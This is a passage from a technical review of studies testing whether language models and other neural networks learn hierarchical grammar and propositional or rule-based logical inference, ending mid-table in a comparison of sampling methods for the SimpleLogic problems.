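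BERT's score on nonsense sentences has not held up well either. Goldberg reported 81% on those with one attractor, but from only 63 pairs and without separating Marvin and Linzen's patterns. In *Does BERT really agree?*, Lasri, Lenci and Poibeau (2022) generated 10,000 meaningless sentences, such as "the gift in the origins reflects", for each pattern. BERT Base did well when no attractor stood between subject and verb, but fell close to chance when one did.

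Lasri and colleagues then changed one word at a time in real Wikipedia sentences. Changing words close to the verb hurt BERT's performance most, even when those words were in a clause that has no bearing on agreement. They concluded that BERT relies partly on word patterns from its training data. Their results also suggest another reason for its weak score on reported statements. In nonsense sentences such as "the prisons insist the surprise happens", BERT did much better once they added "that" after the first verb, so it had probably been reading "the surprise" as the object of "insist". If so, the weak score came from ambiguity and is not evidence that the LSTM had overfitted.

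So pretrained Transformers handle agreement well in ordinary English, but what they have learned is less abstract than a grammatical rule.

### Where a preference for hierarchical grammar comes from

Goldberg's comparison cannot show that the corpus was responsible for BERT's results, because BERT also differed from the 2018 models in size and training task. In a more controlled design, researchers train a model on examples that fit two different rules, then test it on sentences where the rules give different answers.

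The standard case is turning a statement into a question. "My walrus does move the dogs that do wait" becomes "Does my walrus move the dogs that do wait?" English uses the hierarchical rule, which moves the auxiliary of the main clause, but a linear rule that moves the first auxiliary gives the same question here. The two rules give different questions when the subject has a relative clause, as in "my walrus who doesn't sing does move". The hierarchical rule gives "Does my walrus who doesn't sing move?" and the linear rule gives "Doesn't my walrus who sing does move?" If no such question occurs in training, a model that follows the linear rule scores 100% on the in-distribution test and 0% on the out-of-distribution one.

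In *Coloring the Blank Slate* (2022), Mueller, Frank and colleagues ran this test on small models trained from scratch and on four pretrained Transformers: Google's T5, Facebook's BART and their multilingual versions, mT5 and mBART. They also tested a parallel task, turning active sentences into passive ones. Every model got at least 95% of the English in-distribution sentences exactly right. The table gives the percentage of out-of-distribution English sentences in which the model moved the correct word.

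| Model | Pretrained? | Questions | Passives |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | no | 11 | 5 |
| Transformer | no | 7 | 4 |
| T5 | yes | 87 | 100 |
| mT5 | yes | 99 | 100 |
| BART | yes | 96 | 100 |
| mBART | yes | 59 | 80 |

The models trained from scratch had one layer and the pretrained ones had twelve, so size could explain the gap. To check this, Mueller and colleagues reset the large models to random weights and trained them on the task for up to 500 epochs (passes through the data). The best score any of them reached during training was 50%, so depth alone did not produce the hierarchical rule.

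They also searched mT5's corpus for examples that could teach the transformation directly, in which a statement with a relative clause on the subject appears next to the matching question. In 118 million English sentences they found 13 statement–question pairs, all of which also fitted the linear rule. They estimated that the whole corpus would contain about two pairs that did not. mT5 had therefore not simply copied the transformation from examples. It had probably seen many questions of the right form on their own, though, and Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that this could help.

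These results strongly support the view that pretraining can supply a preference for hierarchical grammar. *Transformers Generalize Linearly* (2021) had reached a similar conclusion from models trained from scratch, attributing Transformers' success on grammar mainly to massive training sets. The next two studies showed that pretraining isn't necessary for this preference.

Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, trained small Transformers from scratch on 100,000 examples of the question task and continued long after in-distribution test accuracy had levelled off. Out-of-distribution accuracy kept rising, a delayed improvement called grokking. It reached an average of 80% over ten runs, compared with less than 20% in earlier studies, and several runs were nearly perfect. Earlier researchers had stopped training when in-distribution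 accuracy stopped improving, which was too soon for this task. Models with very few or very many layers rarely found the hierarchical rule.

Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, found a further difference between the studies, in what the models had to predict. Written out with its question, the walrus example has 21 tokens. The first eleven are the statement and a marker that asks for a question, and the last ten are the question itself. Murty and colleagues had used the language modelling objective, which penalises errors on every token:

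loss = −Σᵢ log p(sᵢ | s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁), for i = 1 to 21

The earlier studies used the sequence-to-sequence objective, which sums only over i = 12 to 21, so the model never has to predict the statement. Ahuja and colleagues compared five objectives on five grammar tasks, training every model from scratch. Nearly all the models scored close to 100% in-distribution, but only language modelling gave consistently high scores out of distribution. On English questions it averaged about 75%, with some runs at 100%. The best average for any other objective on that task was 60%, across models with 2 to 16 layers and various widths and numbers of heads.

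The models trained on all five objectives had the same long training on this task, so training time is not enough by itself. The effect also appears in a GRU, a recurrent network, which learned the hierarchical rule under language modelling but not under the sequence-to-sequence objective.

This matters for comparing pretrained models with models trained from scratch, because pretraining both supplies a large corpus and makes the model predict whole sentences. On these tasks, predicting whole sentences was often sufficient on its own. The small datasets contain hints of structure. In half of the training examples, the model only has to copy a statement, and some of those statements have a relative clause on the subject. To predict "does" in "my walrus who doesn't sing does move", a model has to use "walrus" and not the nearer word "sing". According to *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024), the frequency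 of such centre-embedded sentences in the training data pushes a model towards the hierarchical rule.

Ahuja and colleagues argue that networks find the hierarchical rule, which seems more complicated, because it is simpler once the model has to account for whole sentences. They wrote grammars for each rule and compared the grammars using Bayes' theorem, which makes the probability of a grammar G given the data D proportional to P(D | G) × P(G). The first factor measures how well the grammar fits the data, and the second favours small grammars. The hierarchical grammar usually scored higher on datasets where Transformers generalised hierarchically. On one dataset the linear grammar scored higher, and there the Transformers failed to find the hierarchical rule. This is a correlation over a handful of cases, but the prediction could have failed.

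Learning the hierarchical rule does not remove the linear one. Ahuja and colleagues took a model partway through training, when it got 30% of the out-of-distribution questions right, and switched off selected attention heads without changing any weights. One set of remaining heads scored 100% on those questions, and another scored 0%, as the linear rule would. Both sets persisted for most of training, even as the whole model moved towards the hierarchical rule. When the researchers added 10,000 examples consistent only with the hierarchical rule, the linear set never formed. Adding such examples is evidently more dependable than long training on ambiguous data. Results from ambiguous data are also unstable. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), which used the same question task, the scores of repeated training runs fell into two separate clusters.

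Even for grammar, the effect of pretraining depends on the kind of text as well as the amount. Mueller and Linzen (2023), in *How to Plant Trees in LMs*, pretrained small models on different corpora before fine-tuning them on questions. A model chose the right auxiliary 73% of the time after 5 million words of child-directed speech, 67% after 100 million words of general web text, and 27% after 100 million words of Wikipedia. Models trained on Wikipedia needed about a billion words to pass 50%, and adding the child-directed speech to the Wikipedia text did not help.

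### From grammar to inference

There is now broad evidence that Transformers learn a good deal of grammar. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 articles published up to July 2025. On BLiMP, a set of English sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical, models averaged 72%, where guessing gives 50%. The best model matched or beat people in seven of eleven categories. Larger models and models with more training data generally did better.

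The models were weaker in areas of grammar close to logic. The median score was above 85% in every agreement category, but below 75% for quantifiers such as "every" and "some", and for words such as "any" and "ever" that usually need a negative context. In the studies that did not use BLiMP, accuracy was also below average for negation. These tests measure whether models can tell which sentences are acceptable, so they don't directly measure inference. But the results suggest that models learn the form of English more easily than the parts of grammar that depend on meaning. The review is skewed toward BERT and its variants, which supply 58% of the results, and toward English, the only language covered in 69% of the articles.

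*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) tests BERT on inference more directly than Goldberg's study does. McCoy and colleagues suspected that models fine-tuned on everyday inference use shortcuts, such as assuming that a premise implies any sentence built from its words. A model doing this would accept that "the nurse was thanked by the pilot" implies "the nurse thanked the pilot". The researchers built a test set, HANS, with many examples where the shortcuts give the wrong answer, and BERT did very poorly on them. Yet telling the two nurse sentences apart takes only grammar, of a kind that BERT handled well in other tests.

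A model that knows grammar thus may not use it to draw inferences. The fine-tuning data may be the cause, since training does little to correct a shortcut that works on nearly all the examples. Even so, a high agreement score doesn't show that a model is competent at inference. Across the pretrained models that Mueller and Linzen compared, grammar scores had a correlation of 0.57 with performance on a collection of language-understanding tasks and 0.34 with performance on question answering. The second correlation was not statistically significant.

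At a more basic level, grammar is not enough for logical inference. To see that "not (a or b)" entails "not a", a model has to work out that "not" applies to the whole bracket, know what "or" and "not" do to truth values, and rule out any case where the first formula is true and the second is false. Grammar helps only with the first step. Grammatical agreement is a much smaller problem because the model only has to find one noun and copy one property from it.

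The 2018 results give a rough idea of how many errors remain when a model has the correct structure. Evans and colleagues gave a TreeLSTM the correct parse, which is more than any corpus could teach it about structure, and it still got over a fifth of the easy pairs wrong. PossibleWorldNet, which could also check many situations, got nearly all of them right. On that task, most of the errors that remained after a perfect parse had to do with meaning and the search for countermodels, so pretraining would have to help with these as well as with grammar to improve logical inference.

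## 2019 to 2024: The 2018 logic task retested with better models trained from scratch

Researchers kept using Bowman's language after 2018, and usually still trained on pairs with at most six connectives and tested on pairs with seven to twelve. Training methods varied between groups, so scores from different years are only roughly comparable.

The first Transformer scores in this form were very low. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Ordered Memory*, reported 51% at seven operators and 48% at twelve, against 88% and 69% for an LSTM. They had designed their own recurrent network and used the Transformer only as a baseline. Other researchers later copied these figures into their own tables, including Ray Chowdhury and Caragea (2021) in *Modeling Hierarchical Structures with Continuous Recursive Neural Networks*.

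### Two models with identical scores

Shen and colleagues also tested Dehghani and colleagues' Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly. Its scores exactly match the plain Transformer's at all six lengths and on three further tests. Nine exact ties would be very unlikely if both networks had learned something about the task.

The two models probably got identical scores because neither had learned anything about the formulas. Shen and colleagues write that they could not train a Transformer successfully and ended up with one that "only learns the marginal over the labels". Such a model always picks the most common of the seven labels, so any two of them get the same score, which is that label's share of the test pairs. Shen and colleagues mention the problem only for "a Transformer", but the identical scores imply that the Universal Transformer had it too. On their other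 synthetic test, which uses nested operations on lists of digits, the two models scored differently (57.4% and 71.5%).

The 51% therefore doesn't measure how well a Transformer copes with longer formulas. Shen and colleagues suspected a problem intrinsic to attention, and cited Tran and colleagues for a similar result. But Tran and colleagues' Transformer had matched their LSTM when trained on formulas of all lengths, so it had learned the task. The 2019 network had 24 layers, six times as many as the deepest one in the 2018 study, and very deep networks can be hard to train. Depth may not be the whole cause, because *Sparse Universal Transformer* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2023) reported about the same score for a plain Transformer with 12 layers.

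### The retests

Tan and colleagues' own network, the Sparse Universal Transformer, did much better, with 98% at seven operators and 81% at twelve. A year later, *Investigating Recurrent Transformers with Dynamic Halt* (Ray Chowdhury and Caragea, 2024) reported that a plain Transformer could also learn the task. The table gives the percentage of correct labels, rounded to whole numbers.

| Model | Source | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
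|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Shen and colleagues, 2019 | 88 | 84 | 80 | 78 | 71 | 69 |
| Transformer | Shen and colleagues, 2019 | 51 | 52 | 51 | 51 | 51 | 48 |
| Universal Transformer | Shen and colleagues, 2019 | 51 | 52 | 51 | 51 | 51 | 48 |
| Sparse Universal Transformer | Tan and colleagues, 2023 | 98 | 97 | 94 | 90 | 88 | 81 |
| Transformer | Ray Chowdhury and Caragea, 2024 | 91 | 81 | 73 | 65 | 58 | 54 |
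| Universal Transformer | Ray Chowdhury and Caragea, 2024 | 77 | 65 | 57 | 51 | 50 | 47 |
| Gated Universal Transformer | Ray Chowdhury and Caragea, 2024 | 96 | 85 | 75 | 67 | 59 | 52 |

At seven operators, the plain Transformer from 2024 scores 40 points higher than the one from 2019 and slightly higher than the LSTM. Its accuracy then falls by about seven points with each added operator, and the LSTM is ahead from eight operators onward. At twelve operators, the Transformer is only six points above the 48% that a model gets by always choosing the most common label.

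### Position signals and other settings

The most visible change in 2024 was a newer way of encoding positions. The original Transformer's position vectors depend on absolute position, and a formula with twelve operators has positions that never occurred in training, so the network never learned to use the vectors for those positions. Ray Chowdhury and Caragea used xPos, which rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to the token's position. The attention score between two tokens then depends on the distance between them rather than their absolute positions. In "not (a or b)", for example, "not" is the same distance from "or" wherever the phrase occurs in a longer formula. Tan and colleagues also used relative positions, with learned signals only for the token itself and its immediate neighbours.

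xPos can't be credited with the whole improvement, because other settings also changed. Ray Chowdhury and Caragea raised the learning rate gradually over the first 4,000 training steps, a common precaution against unstable training. They also had the network summarise each formula separately, as Tran and colleagues had done, whereas Shen and colleagues mainly fed theirs both formulas as one sequence.

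This last difference fits the earlier results fairly well. Evans and colleagues, Shen and colleagues, and Tan and colleagues all found that plain Transformers that read both formulas together scored close to chance. Tran and colleagues, and later Ray Chowdhury and Caragea, found that those that summarised each formula separately learned the task. But Shen and colleagues also tried separate summaries without success, and the Sparse Universal Transformer did very well with both formulas in one sequence. Separate summaries may just make it easier for training to get started.

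### Repeating one layer, learned stopping and gating

The Universal Transformer repeats one layer because nested formulas need the same operation at many depths. In an ordinary Transformer, each layer has its own weights, so if the early layers learn to evaluate "and" in inner brackets, the later layers that handle outer brackets have to learn it separately. A training set of short formulas may give those later layers few examples to learn from. With shared weights, whatever the network learns at one depth is available at all the others.

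Sharing one layer takes much more computation, however, because the layer has to be about twelve times as large to hold as many weights as twelve ordinary layers, and the network still runs it twelve times. Tan and colleagues reduced the computation by splitting the layer into 12 attention modules and 12 feed-forward modules, with a small network that picks four of each for every token at every step. The modules partly specialised by operator. One attention module responded mainly to "or", and the network used different modules for "not" than for "and" and "or".

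Their network also learns when to stop. After each pass l, it estimates for each token a probability ĥ that the token needs no further processing. The probability that the token stops at exactly pass l is

pₗ = ĥₗ × (1 − ĥ₁)(1 − ĥ₂) … (1 − ĥₗ₋₁)

If ĥ is 0.5 after every pass, the token stops at the third with probability 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. The token's output is the average of its vectors from all passes, weighted by these probabilities. Once the probabilities add up to 0.999, the network stops updating the token. Tan and colleagues found that the network used more passes on formulas with more operators. But learned stopping may not explain much of the accuracy, since on a separate task, turning questions into database queries, it raised the average score of a similar network only from 56.9% to 58.4%.

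Tan and colleagues took their logic result as confirmation of Tran and colleagues' argument that recurrence helps. The 2024 results make this doubtful. Ray Chowdhury and Caragea's Universal Transformer also repeats one layer and uses nearly the same stopping rule, but it did worse than their plain Transformer at every length. They also tested a network closer to an LSTM, which reads the input in chunks of ten tokens and passes a memory from one chunk to the next. It scored 77% at seven operators and 50% at twelve, again below the plain Transformer.

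Ray Chowdhury and Caragea suspected that stopping each token separately was the problem. In "a or (b and c)", the outer "or" has to wait for the result of the bracket, and a token that stops too early can never use it. Their Gated Universal Transformer replaces this with a single stopping decision for the whole formula, informed by what the next pass would produce. It also adds a gate, a learned number g between 0 and 1 for each component of each vector:

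new vector = g × updated vector + (1 − g) × old vector

With g near 0, a token keeps its current value while other parts of the formula change, and it can still update later.

These changes raised accuracy at seven operators from 77% to 96%. Restoring separate stopping decisions lowered accuracy by 16 points, removing the gate lowered it by three, and removing the look at the next pass lowered it by one. At twelve operators, though, the improved network scored 52%, no better than the plain Transformer. Gating and better stopping helped it learn the task but not generalize to much longer formulas. It is still unclear why the Sparse Universal Transformer kept 81% accuracy at that length. It differs from the others in its modules, its position signals and the way it receives the formulas, and these experiments don't separate the effects of the three.

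### Networks that build their own tree

Tree-structured networks given the correct parse do well on this test. The best one that Shen and colleagues trained scored 98% at seven operators and 96% at twelve. Their Ordered Memory network isn't given the parse. It reads the formula from left to right, keeps a stack of partial results, and learns when to merge them. It scored 98% at seven operators and 92% at twelve.

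The Continuous Recursive Neural Network, which Ray Chowdhury and Caragea introduced in 2021, also has to find the tree by itself. At each step it estimates, for every position, the probability that its content should merge into the next position to the right. Positions that have merged fade out, and the network stops when only one is left. Because merges can be partial, ordinary training can adjust them gradually. The network scored 98% at seven operators and 93% at twelve. A version that merges strictly from left to right still scored 81% at twelve, compared with 69% for the LSTM. So part of the network's advantage comes from its function for combining two vectors, which was taken from Ordered Memory.

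In a second comparison, Ray Chowdhury and Caragea (2024), in *On the Design Space Between Transformers and Recursive Neural Nets*, tested this network against a plain Transformer and the Neural Data Router, a Transformer variant that Róbert Csordás and two colleagues introduced in 2022. The router repeats one layer and uses gates, but its main novelty is that each token prefers the nearest match. If cᵢⱼ, between 0 and 1, measures how well token j matches what token i is looking for, the attention weight is

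aᵢⱼ = cᵢⱼ × the product of (1 − cᵢₖ) over all tokens k closer to i than j

If two tokens both match with 0.9, the nearer one gets a weight of 0.9 and the farther one 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, whereas ordinary attention would weight them equally. This suits formulas, where computing an operator usually requires the closest finished result and not similar symbols far away. The scores are medians of three runs.

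| Model | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 91 | 82 | 73 | 67 | 57 | 52 |
| Neural Data Router | 94 | 89 | 87 | 81 | 78 | 74 |
| Continuous Recursive Neural Network | 98 | 97 | 96 | 95 | 94 | 92 |

The router's lead over the Transformer grew from three points to 22 at twelve operators. The router repeats one layer, so Ray Chowdhury and Caragea could also run it for 30 passes instead of 15 at test time. The extra passes slightly lowered accuracy at every length, so the decline on longer formulas isn't simply due to too few passes.

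Another test measures whether models can handle patterns left out of the training set. Shen and colleagues made three versions of increasing difficulty. The table shows accuracy on the omitted patterns. A model that always picks the most common label would score 51% to 53%.

| Model | "and (not a)" missing | "and (not …)" missing | "and (not …)" and "or (not …)" missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 84 | 60 | 59 |
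| TreeLSTM (receives the parse) | 91 | 84 | 76 |
| Sparse Universal Transformer | 97 | 94 | 52 |
| Ordered Memory | 94 | 91 | 81 |
| Continuous Recursive Neural Network | 99 | 98 | 92 |

The Sparse Universal Transformer did very well on the first two versions but fell to the level of guessing on the third, where no training formula has a negation directly after "and" or "or". Evidently it could handle the pattern with one operator after seeing it with the other, but could not work it out from the meanings of the separate parts. Ordered Memory and the Continuous Recursive Neural Network did far better, probably because they merge a negation the same way wherever it occurs.

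### Writing a solution instead of choosing a label

All of these models choose a label. Hahn, Kreber and colleagues (2020), in *Teaching Temporal Logics to Neural Networks*, instead trained Transformers from scratch to write out a solution. For a propositional formula, a solution is a choice of truth values that makes it true. For example, "a0b1" means that a is false and b is true. The network may leave out letters if the values it does give make the formula true regardless of the others.

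Hahn and colleagues generated a million formulas with up to five letters and 35 symbols, and used a conventional solver to find one solution for each. They ran similar experiments on temporal logic, which engineers use to specify how hardware and software should behave over time. Its formulas use terms such as "always", "eventually" and "until", and a solution is a sequence of situations that satisfies the formula. A formula usually has many solutions, so they counted any valid solution as correct and separately recorded how often the network's answer matched the solver's exactly.

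| Test | Correct (%) | Same as the solver's (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Propositional, sizes seen in training | 96.5 | 58.1 |
| Propositional, 35 to 50 symbols | 86.1 | 35.8 |
| Temporal, random formulas, sizes seen in training | 98.5 | 83.8 |
| Temporal, random formulas, up to 50 symbols | 92.2 | 67.6 |
| Temporal, patterns common in practice | 96.8 | 69.1 |

In more than a third of the propositional cases, the network found a correct solution that differed from the solver's, so it had learned more than how to imitate the solver. The 96.5% is less impressive than it looks, because many short formulas are easy to make true. For example, "c or e" holds whenever c is true. A network trained and tested on harder formulas, with up to 15 letters, got 65.1% right.

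For the tests on larger formulas, Hahn and colleagues gave each symbol a position signal that describes its place in the formula's tree, which effectively gave the network the parse. With ordinary position signals, accuracy on the larger propositional formulas fell to 75.7%, although both kinds of signal worked equally well at the sizes seen in training. The networks also did badly when the kind of formula changed. One trained on random temporal formulas solved 24.7% of the practical patterns, and one trained on the patterns solved 38.5% of the random formulas.

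When a network writes out a solution, a program can check it, which a bare label doesn't allow. Checking an assignment takes one evaluation of the formula, while finding one may mean searching the whole truth table. An unreliable network can therefore still be useful, because a quick check catches its wrong answers. Hahn and colleagues collected temporal formulas on which the solver had found nothing within 60 seconds, and the network solved 83% of them, taking 15 seconds on average.

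But the network can only disprove entailment. If it finds a solution to "A and not B", that countermodel proves that A does not entail B. If it finds none, either A entails B or the network missed a countermodel. The network was trained only on formulas that have solutions, so it never had to recognise one without a solution.

### How much of the failure was due to settings

Always choosing the most common label is 51% accurate at seven operators and 48% at twelve. The best networks that don't receive the parse reach about 98% and 93%. At seven operators, the plain Transformer of 2024 gains roughly 40 of the 47 points between these two scores. At twelve, it gains roughly six of 45, and the Sparse Universal Transformer gains roughly 33.

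The failure to learn the task at all was therefore mostly due to settings, but the failure on much longer formulas was not, at least for a plain Transformer that has trained only on short ones and must answer without writing out any steps. Later work supports the results of Tran and colleagues on this point, since their LSTM also generalised better to longer formulas. It gives less support to their explanation that recurrence made the difference, because the accuracy of the recurrent Transformers of 2024 mostly dropped just as steeply, while the router improved a great deal by changing how attention works.

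The near-chance score that Evans and colleagues reported in 2018 is harder to interpret, because none of these researchers reran that dataset. The 2018 Transformer may have failed to train, as Shen and colleagues' did. The architecture can probably learn what the operators mean, since Hahn and colleagues' Transformers learned to find truth values that make propositional formulas true.

A larger training set may not solve the length problem either. Ray Chowdhury and Caragea trained a Transformer on a million nested list problems of at most 100 tokens, about ten times their usual number. It got 19% right on problems of 200 to 300 tokens, compared with 99.9% for their recursive network. The task involves list operations rather than logic, but the result suggests that more short examples do not teach a plain Transformer to handle long ones.

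## 2020 to 2022: Models fine-tuned on English rules score near 100%, then fail when the sampling changes

After Goldberg's grammar results, an obvious next step was to fine-tune a pretrained Transformer on logic. Clark, Tafjord and Richardson did this with rules written in English in *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language* (2020). They wanted a program that could draw conclusions from ordinary sentences without anyone first translating them into formulas.

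### True-or-false questions about simple English rules

Each problem lists up to 16 facts and nine rules, followed by a statement that the model has to label true or false. In one problem, Bob is big, big people are rough, and all rough people are green, so "Bob is green" is true. This statement has a reasoning depth of two because its proof applies two rules in succession. A statement that repeats a fact has depth zero.

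A program generated the problems by drawing random facts and rules, applying the rules until nothing new followed, choosing statements at each depth, and turning everything into English with templates. Half of the statements were true, so guessing would score 50%. Any statement that doesn't follow from the facts and rules counts as false, whereas under entailment a statement and its negation can both fail to follow. This convention sometimes gives odd results. Given only the rule that a car without gas isn't working, the right answer is that the car isn't working, because nothing proves that it has gas.

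Clark and colleagues made five datasets of 100,000 examples each, with maximum depths of zero, one, two, three and five. They fine-tuned one copy of RoBERTa, Facebook's improved version of BERT, on each dataset. The table shows each copy's accuracy on the deepest dataset.

| Depth of the test question | Trained to depth 0 | To depth 1 | To depth 2 | To depth 3 | To depth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
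| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 57.9 | 99.0 | 98.8 | 98.5 | 98.4 |
| 2 | 34.3 | 36.8 | 98.8 | 98.8 | 98.4 |
| 3 | 20.4 | 23.1 | 71.1 | 98.5 | 98.8 |
| 4 | 10.2 | 11.4 | 43.4 | 98.8 | 99.2 |
| 5 | 11.2 | 12.3 | 37.2 | 97.6 | 99.8 |

The copy trained to depth three answered 97.6% of depth-five questions correctly. This looked like an advance, because the plain Transformers that other researchers trained from scratch on Bowman's language lost accuracy with every operator beyond the training limit. But the test went only two steps beyond the training depth.

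The copies trained to depth zero or one did far worse than chance on deep questions. Clark and colleagues explain that the depth-zero copy had learned to answer "false" to everything except the listed facts, which was always right in its training data. Most of the deep test questions involve provable statements, so answering "false" was nearly always wrong there.

### Tests beyond the training templates

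Clark and colleagues also tested their models on a well-known logic puzzle about which birds can fly and four sets of rules about electrical circuits, none of which their program had written. The model trained to depth five scored above 90% on all but the largest circuit problem, where it got 76.7%, while the model trained only to depth one got 97.5%. They traced most of the errors to a kind of unprovable statement that was very rare in the training data, and warned that a model trained on varied problems can still have unexpected blind spots.

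Accuracy also fell when the wording changed. Crowdworkers rewrote the facts and rules in their own words, so that "Charlie is green" might become a remark about his green teeth. Without further training, the model trained on problems up to depth five got 66.6% of these questions right, and only 25.4% of those at depth four. After training on other rewritten problems, a model reached 98.8%.

Clark and colleagues took about 5,900 provable statements and deleted one sentence at a time from the facts and rules. Deleting an irrelevant sentence left the model's answer unchanged over 99% of the time. Deleting a sentence essential to the proof should change the answer from true to false, but it did so in only 81% of cases. In the rest, the model still answered "true" with no proof left. A program that searched for a proof would change its answer every time, so in those cases the model was relying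 on something other than the proof.

### How much pretraining contributed

To see whether the results depended on RoBERTa, Clark and colleagues trained BERT and ESIM, an LSTM-based model not pretrained on large amounts of text, on the same data. These are the scores after training to depth three.

| Model | Pretrained? | New questions up to depth 3 | Questions up to depth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | yes | 99.3 | 98.9 |
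| BERT | yes | 97.0 | 95.3 |
| ESIM | no | 84.2 | 79.6 |

On test questions drawn the same way as its training data, ESIM's accuracy fell from 90.3% with one-step problems to 80.0% with problems up to depth five, while RoBERTa's stayed above 99%. Pretraining may explain part of the gap, but ESIM also has a different architecture, so this comparison alone can't establish the cause.

Clark and colleagues therefore tested the effect of pretraining more directly. They systematically replaced every word in the depth-three dataset with a random word, which destroyed the grammar but kept the logical pattern. RoBERTa scored 83.3% on this version, compared with 99.3% on the original English. They concluded that RoBERTa's pretrained knowledge made the task easier to learn.

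If each word always had the same replacement, the two versions should be about equally hard for a network that starts from random weights, because it has not yet learned what "if" or "green" means. So the 16-point loss reflects how much RoBERTa relied on already knowing English. Its 83.3% is close to the 84.2% that ESIM scored on the original text. But RoBERTa kept its pretrained weights in this test, and the old associations of the substitute words could have lowered its score, so the same network might not score 83.3% if trained from scratch.

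The test also doesn't show whether pretraining helped with syntax or with inference. To use "big people are rough", a model has to recognise a rule, find its condition and conclusion, and match "big" with the fact about Bob. A model pretrained on English can already do most of this, but applying one rule after another could be just as hard for it as for any other network.

### A larger pretrained model generalises better

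In *Critical Thinking for Language Models*, Betz, Voigt and Richardson (2020) studied what a model learns from a few patterns of argument. They fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-2 on generated arguments, mixed in equal parts with news stories and books. The models learned to predict the next word, as in pretraining, rather than to choose a label, and were tested on whether they could complete an argument's conclusion correctly.

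A typical argument states that every workmate of Brad is a classmate of James and that no classmate of James is a classmate of Theodore. The model has to complete the conclusion that every workmate of Brad is... with "not a classmate of Theodore". Betz and colleagues derived the corpus's 71 argument patterns from eight basic ones. Some copies of GPT-2 trained on only three patterns: applying a general rule to a case, reversing a rule (if every artist is a beekeeper, whoever isn't a beekeeper isn't an artist) and chaining two rules.

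The largest model Betz and colleagues fine-tuned has 762 million weights. On inference patterns missing from its training data, it completed the conclusion correctly, including any "not", in 60.3% of cases, up from 10.7% before fine-tuning. It gave the exact opposite in 16.9%, up from 1.5%. When the subject matter and phrasing were also unfamiliar, 45.8% of its completions were correct and 22.1% were the opposite. They found that new patterns were hardest when they involved negation.

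They also wrote one argument by hand, in a form unlike any of their templates: every philosopher is mortal and Hermes is not mortal, so Hermes is not a philosopher. Each model completed it 100 times. The fine-tuned model with 762 million weights gave the right conclusion every time, although the reasoning pattern was not among the three it had trained on. The same model without fine-tuning gave it twice. A fine-tuned model with 117 million weights also gave it twice, and sometimes wrote about the football clubs and shampoo brands in its training arguments instead.

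Betz and colleagues suggest that general language skill helps a model apply argument patterns beyond the templates it learned them from. One argument is thin evidence, but the comparison is useful because the smaller and larger models had the same fine-tuning data. It suggests that a larger pretrained network can gain more from the same few examples. It doesn't show that more pretraining text helps, because both models were pretrained on the same corpus.

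### A narrower problem, and a BERT that solves it by hand

The main reply to Clark and colleagues came from Zhang and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles. Their SimpleLogic problems are simpler than those of Clark and colleagues, with only one person, Alice, and no negation. Each problem uses 5 to 30 adjectives and up to four times as many rules. Each rule has one to three conditions, and the reasoning depth is at most six. The wording never varies, and the meanings of the adjectives don't matter.

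A standard method for solving such problems is forward chaining. It starts from the facts, applies every rule whose conditions are all proved, adds the conclusions to the facts, and repeats until nothing new follows. One of Zhang and colleagues' problems states that Alice is shiny, tender and lonely, and asks whether she is dull. Six of its more than 60 rules are enough to show the method:

- If lonely, then tame.
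- If tender, then hypocritical.
- If tame, then friendly.
- If lonely and hypocritical, then perfect.
- If friendly, then dull.
- If lonely and plain, then inquisitive.

| Round | Newly proved | Why |
|---|---|---|
| start | shiny, tender, lonely | given as facts |
| 1 | tame, hypocritical | from lonely; from tender |
| 2 | friendly, perfect | from tame; from lonely and hypocritical |
| 3 | dull | from friendly |
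| 4 | nothing | no other rule applies |

The answer is true, with a reasoning depth of three. The last rule never applies because nothing proves that Alice is plain. The method also proved "hypocritical" and "perfect", which this question didn't need, because it derives every conclusion that follows from the facts and rules.

To prove that n layers are enough for depth n − 2, Zhang and colleagues set BERT's weights by hand so that it carries out forward chaining. The first layer stores each rule as a single vector with four parts, three for the conditions and one for the conclusion. Each part holds a code for the adjective and a number for its truth value. Rules with fewer than three conditions get extra ones that are always true, and a fact becomes a rule whose conditions are always true.

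Each middle layer performs one round of forward chaining. Attention compares the code of each condition with the codes of all the conclusions and copies over the truth value of the match. The value comes out between 0.8 and 1 if something has proved the adjective, and between 0 and 0.2 otherwise. If a, b and c are the values for a rule's three conditions, the feed-forward network computes the truth value of its conclusion as

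10 × [ReLU(a + b + c − 2.3) − ReLU(a + b + c − 2.4)]

where ReLU(x) is x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. When all three conditions are true, the sum is at least 2.4 and the result is 1. When one is false, the sum is at most 1 + 1 + 0.2 = 2.2 and the result is 0. The last layer reads off the answer to the question. The 12 layers of BERT Base are more than the problems need, so if a trained BERT fails on them, the cause must lie in the training.

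### Two ways to draw the same problems

Zhang and colleagues then trained BERT on examples, which raised the question of how to choose them. Drawing every possible problem with equal probability wouldn't work. Large problems so outnumber small ones that more than 99.99% of the examples would have the maximum of 30 adjectives and 120 rules. They used two other methods:

- The rule-first method draws the number of adjectives, facts and rules, then picks random facts and rules of those numbers. Forward chaining determines the answer at the end.
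- The label-first method begins with the answers. It marks each adjective as true or false, then draws facts and rules that agree with the marks. For example, it never adds a rule whose conditions are all true and whose conclusion is false.

Either method can produce any SimpleLogic problem, and a problem's correct answer doesn't depend on which method produced it. The methods differ only in how often they produce each problem, so a model that had learned forward chaining would do equally well on both.

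Zhang and colleagues generated 560,000 examples with each method, 80,000 at each depth from zero to six. They trained one BERT Base model on each set and tested both models on both kinds of problem.

| Trained on | Tested on | Depth 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-first | Rule-first | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 98.3 | 97.5 | 95.5 |
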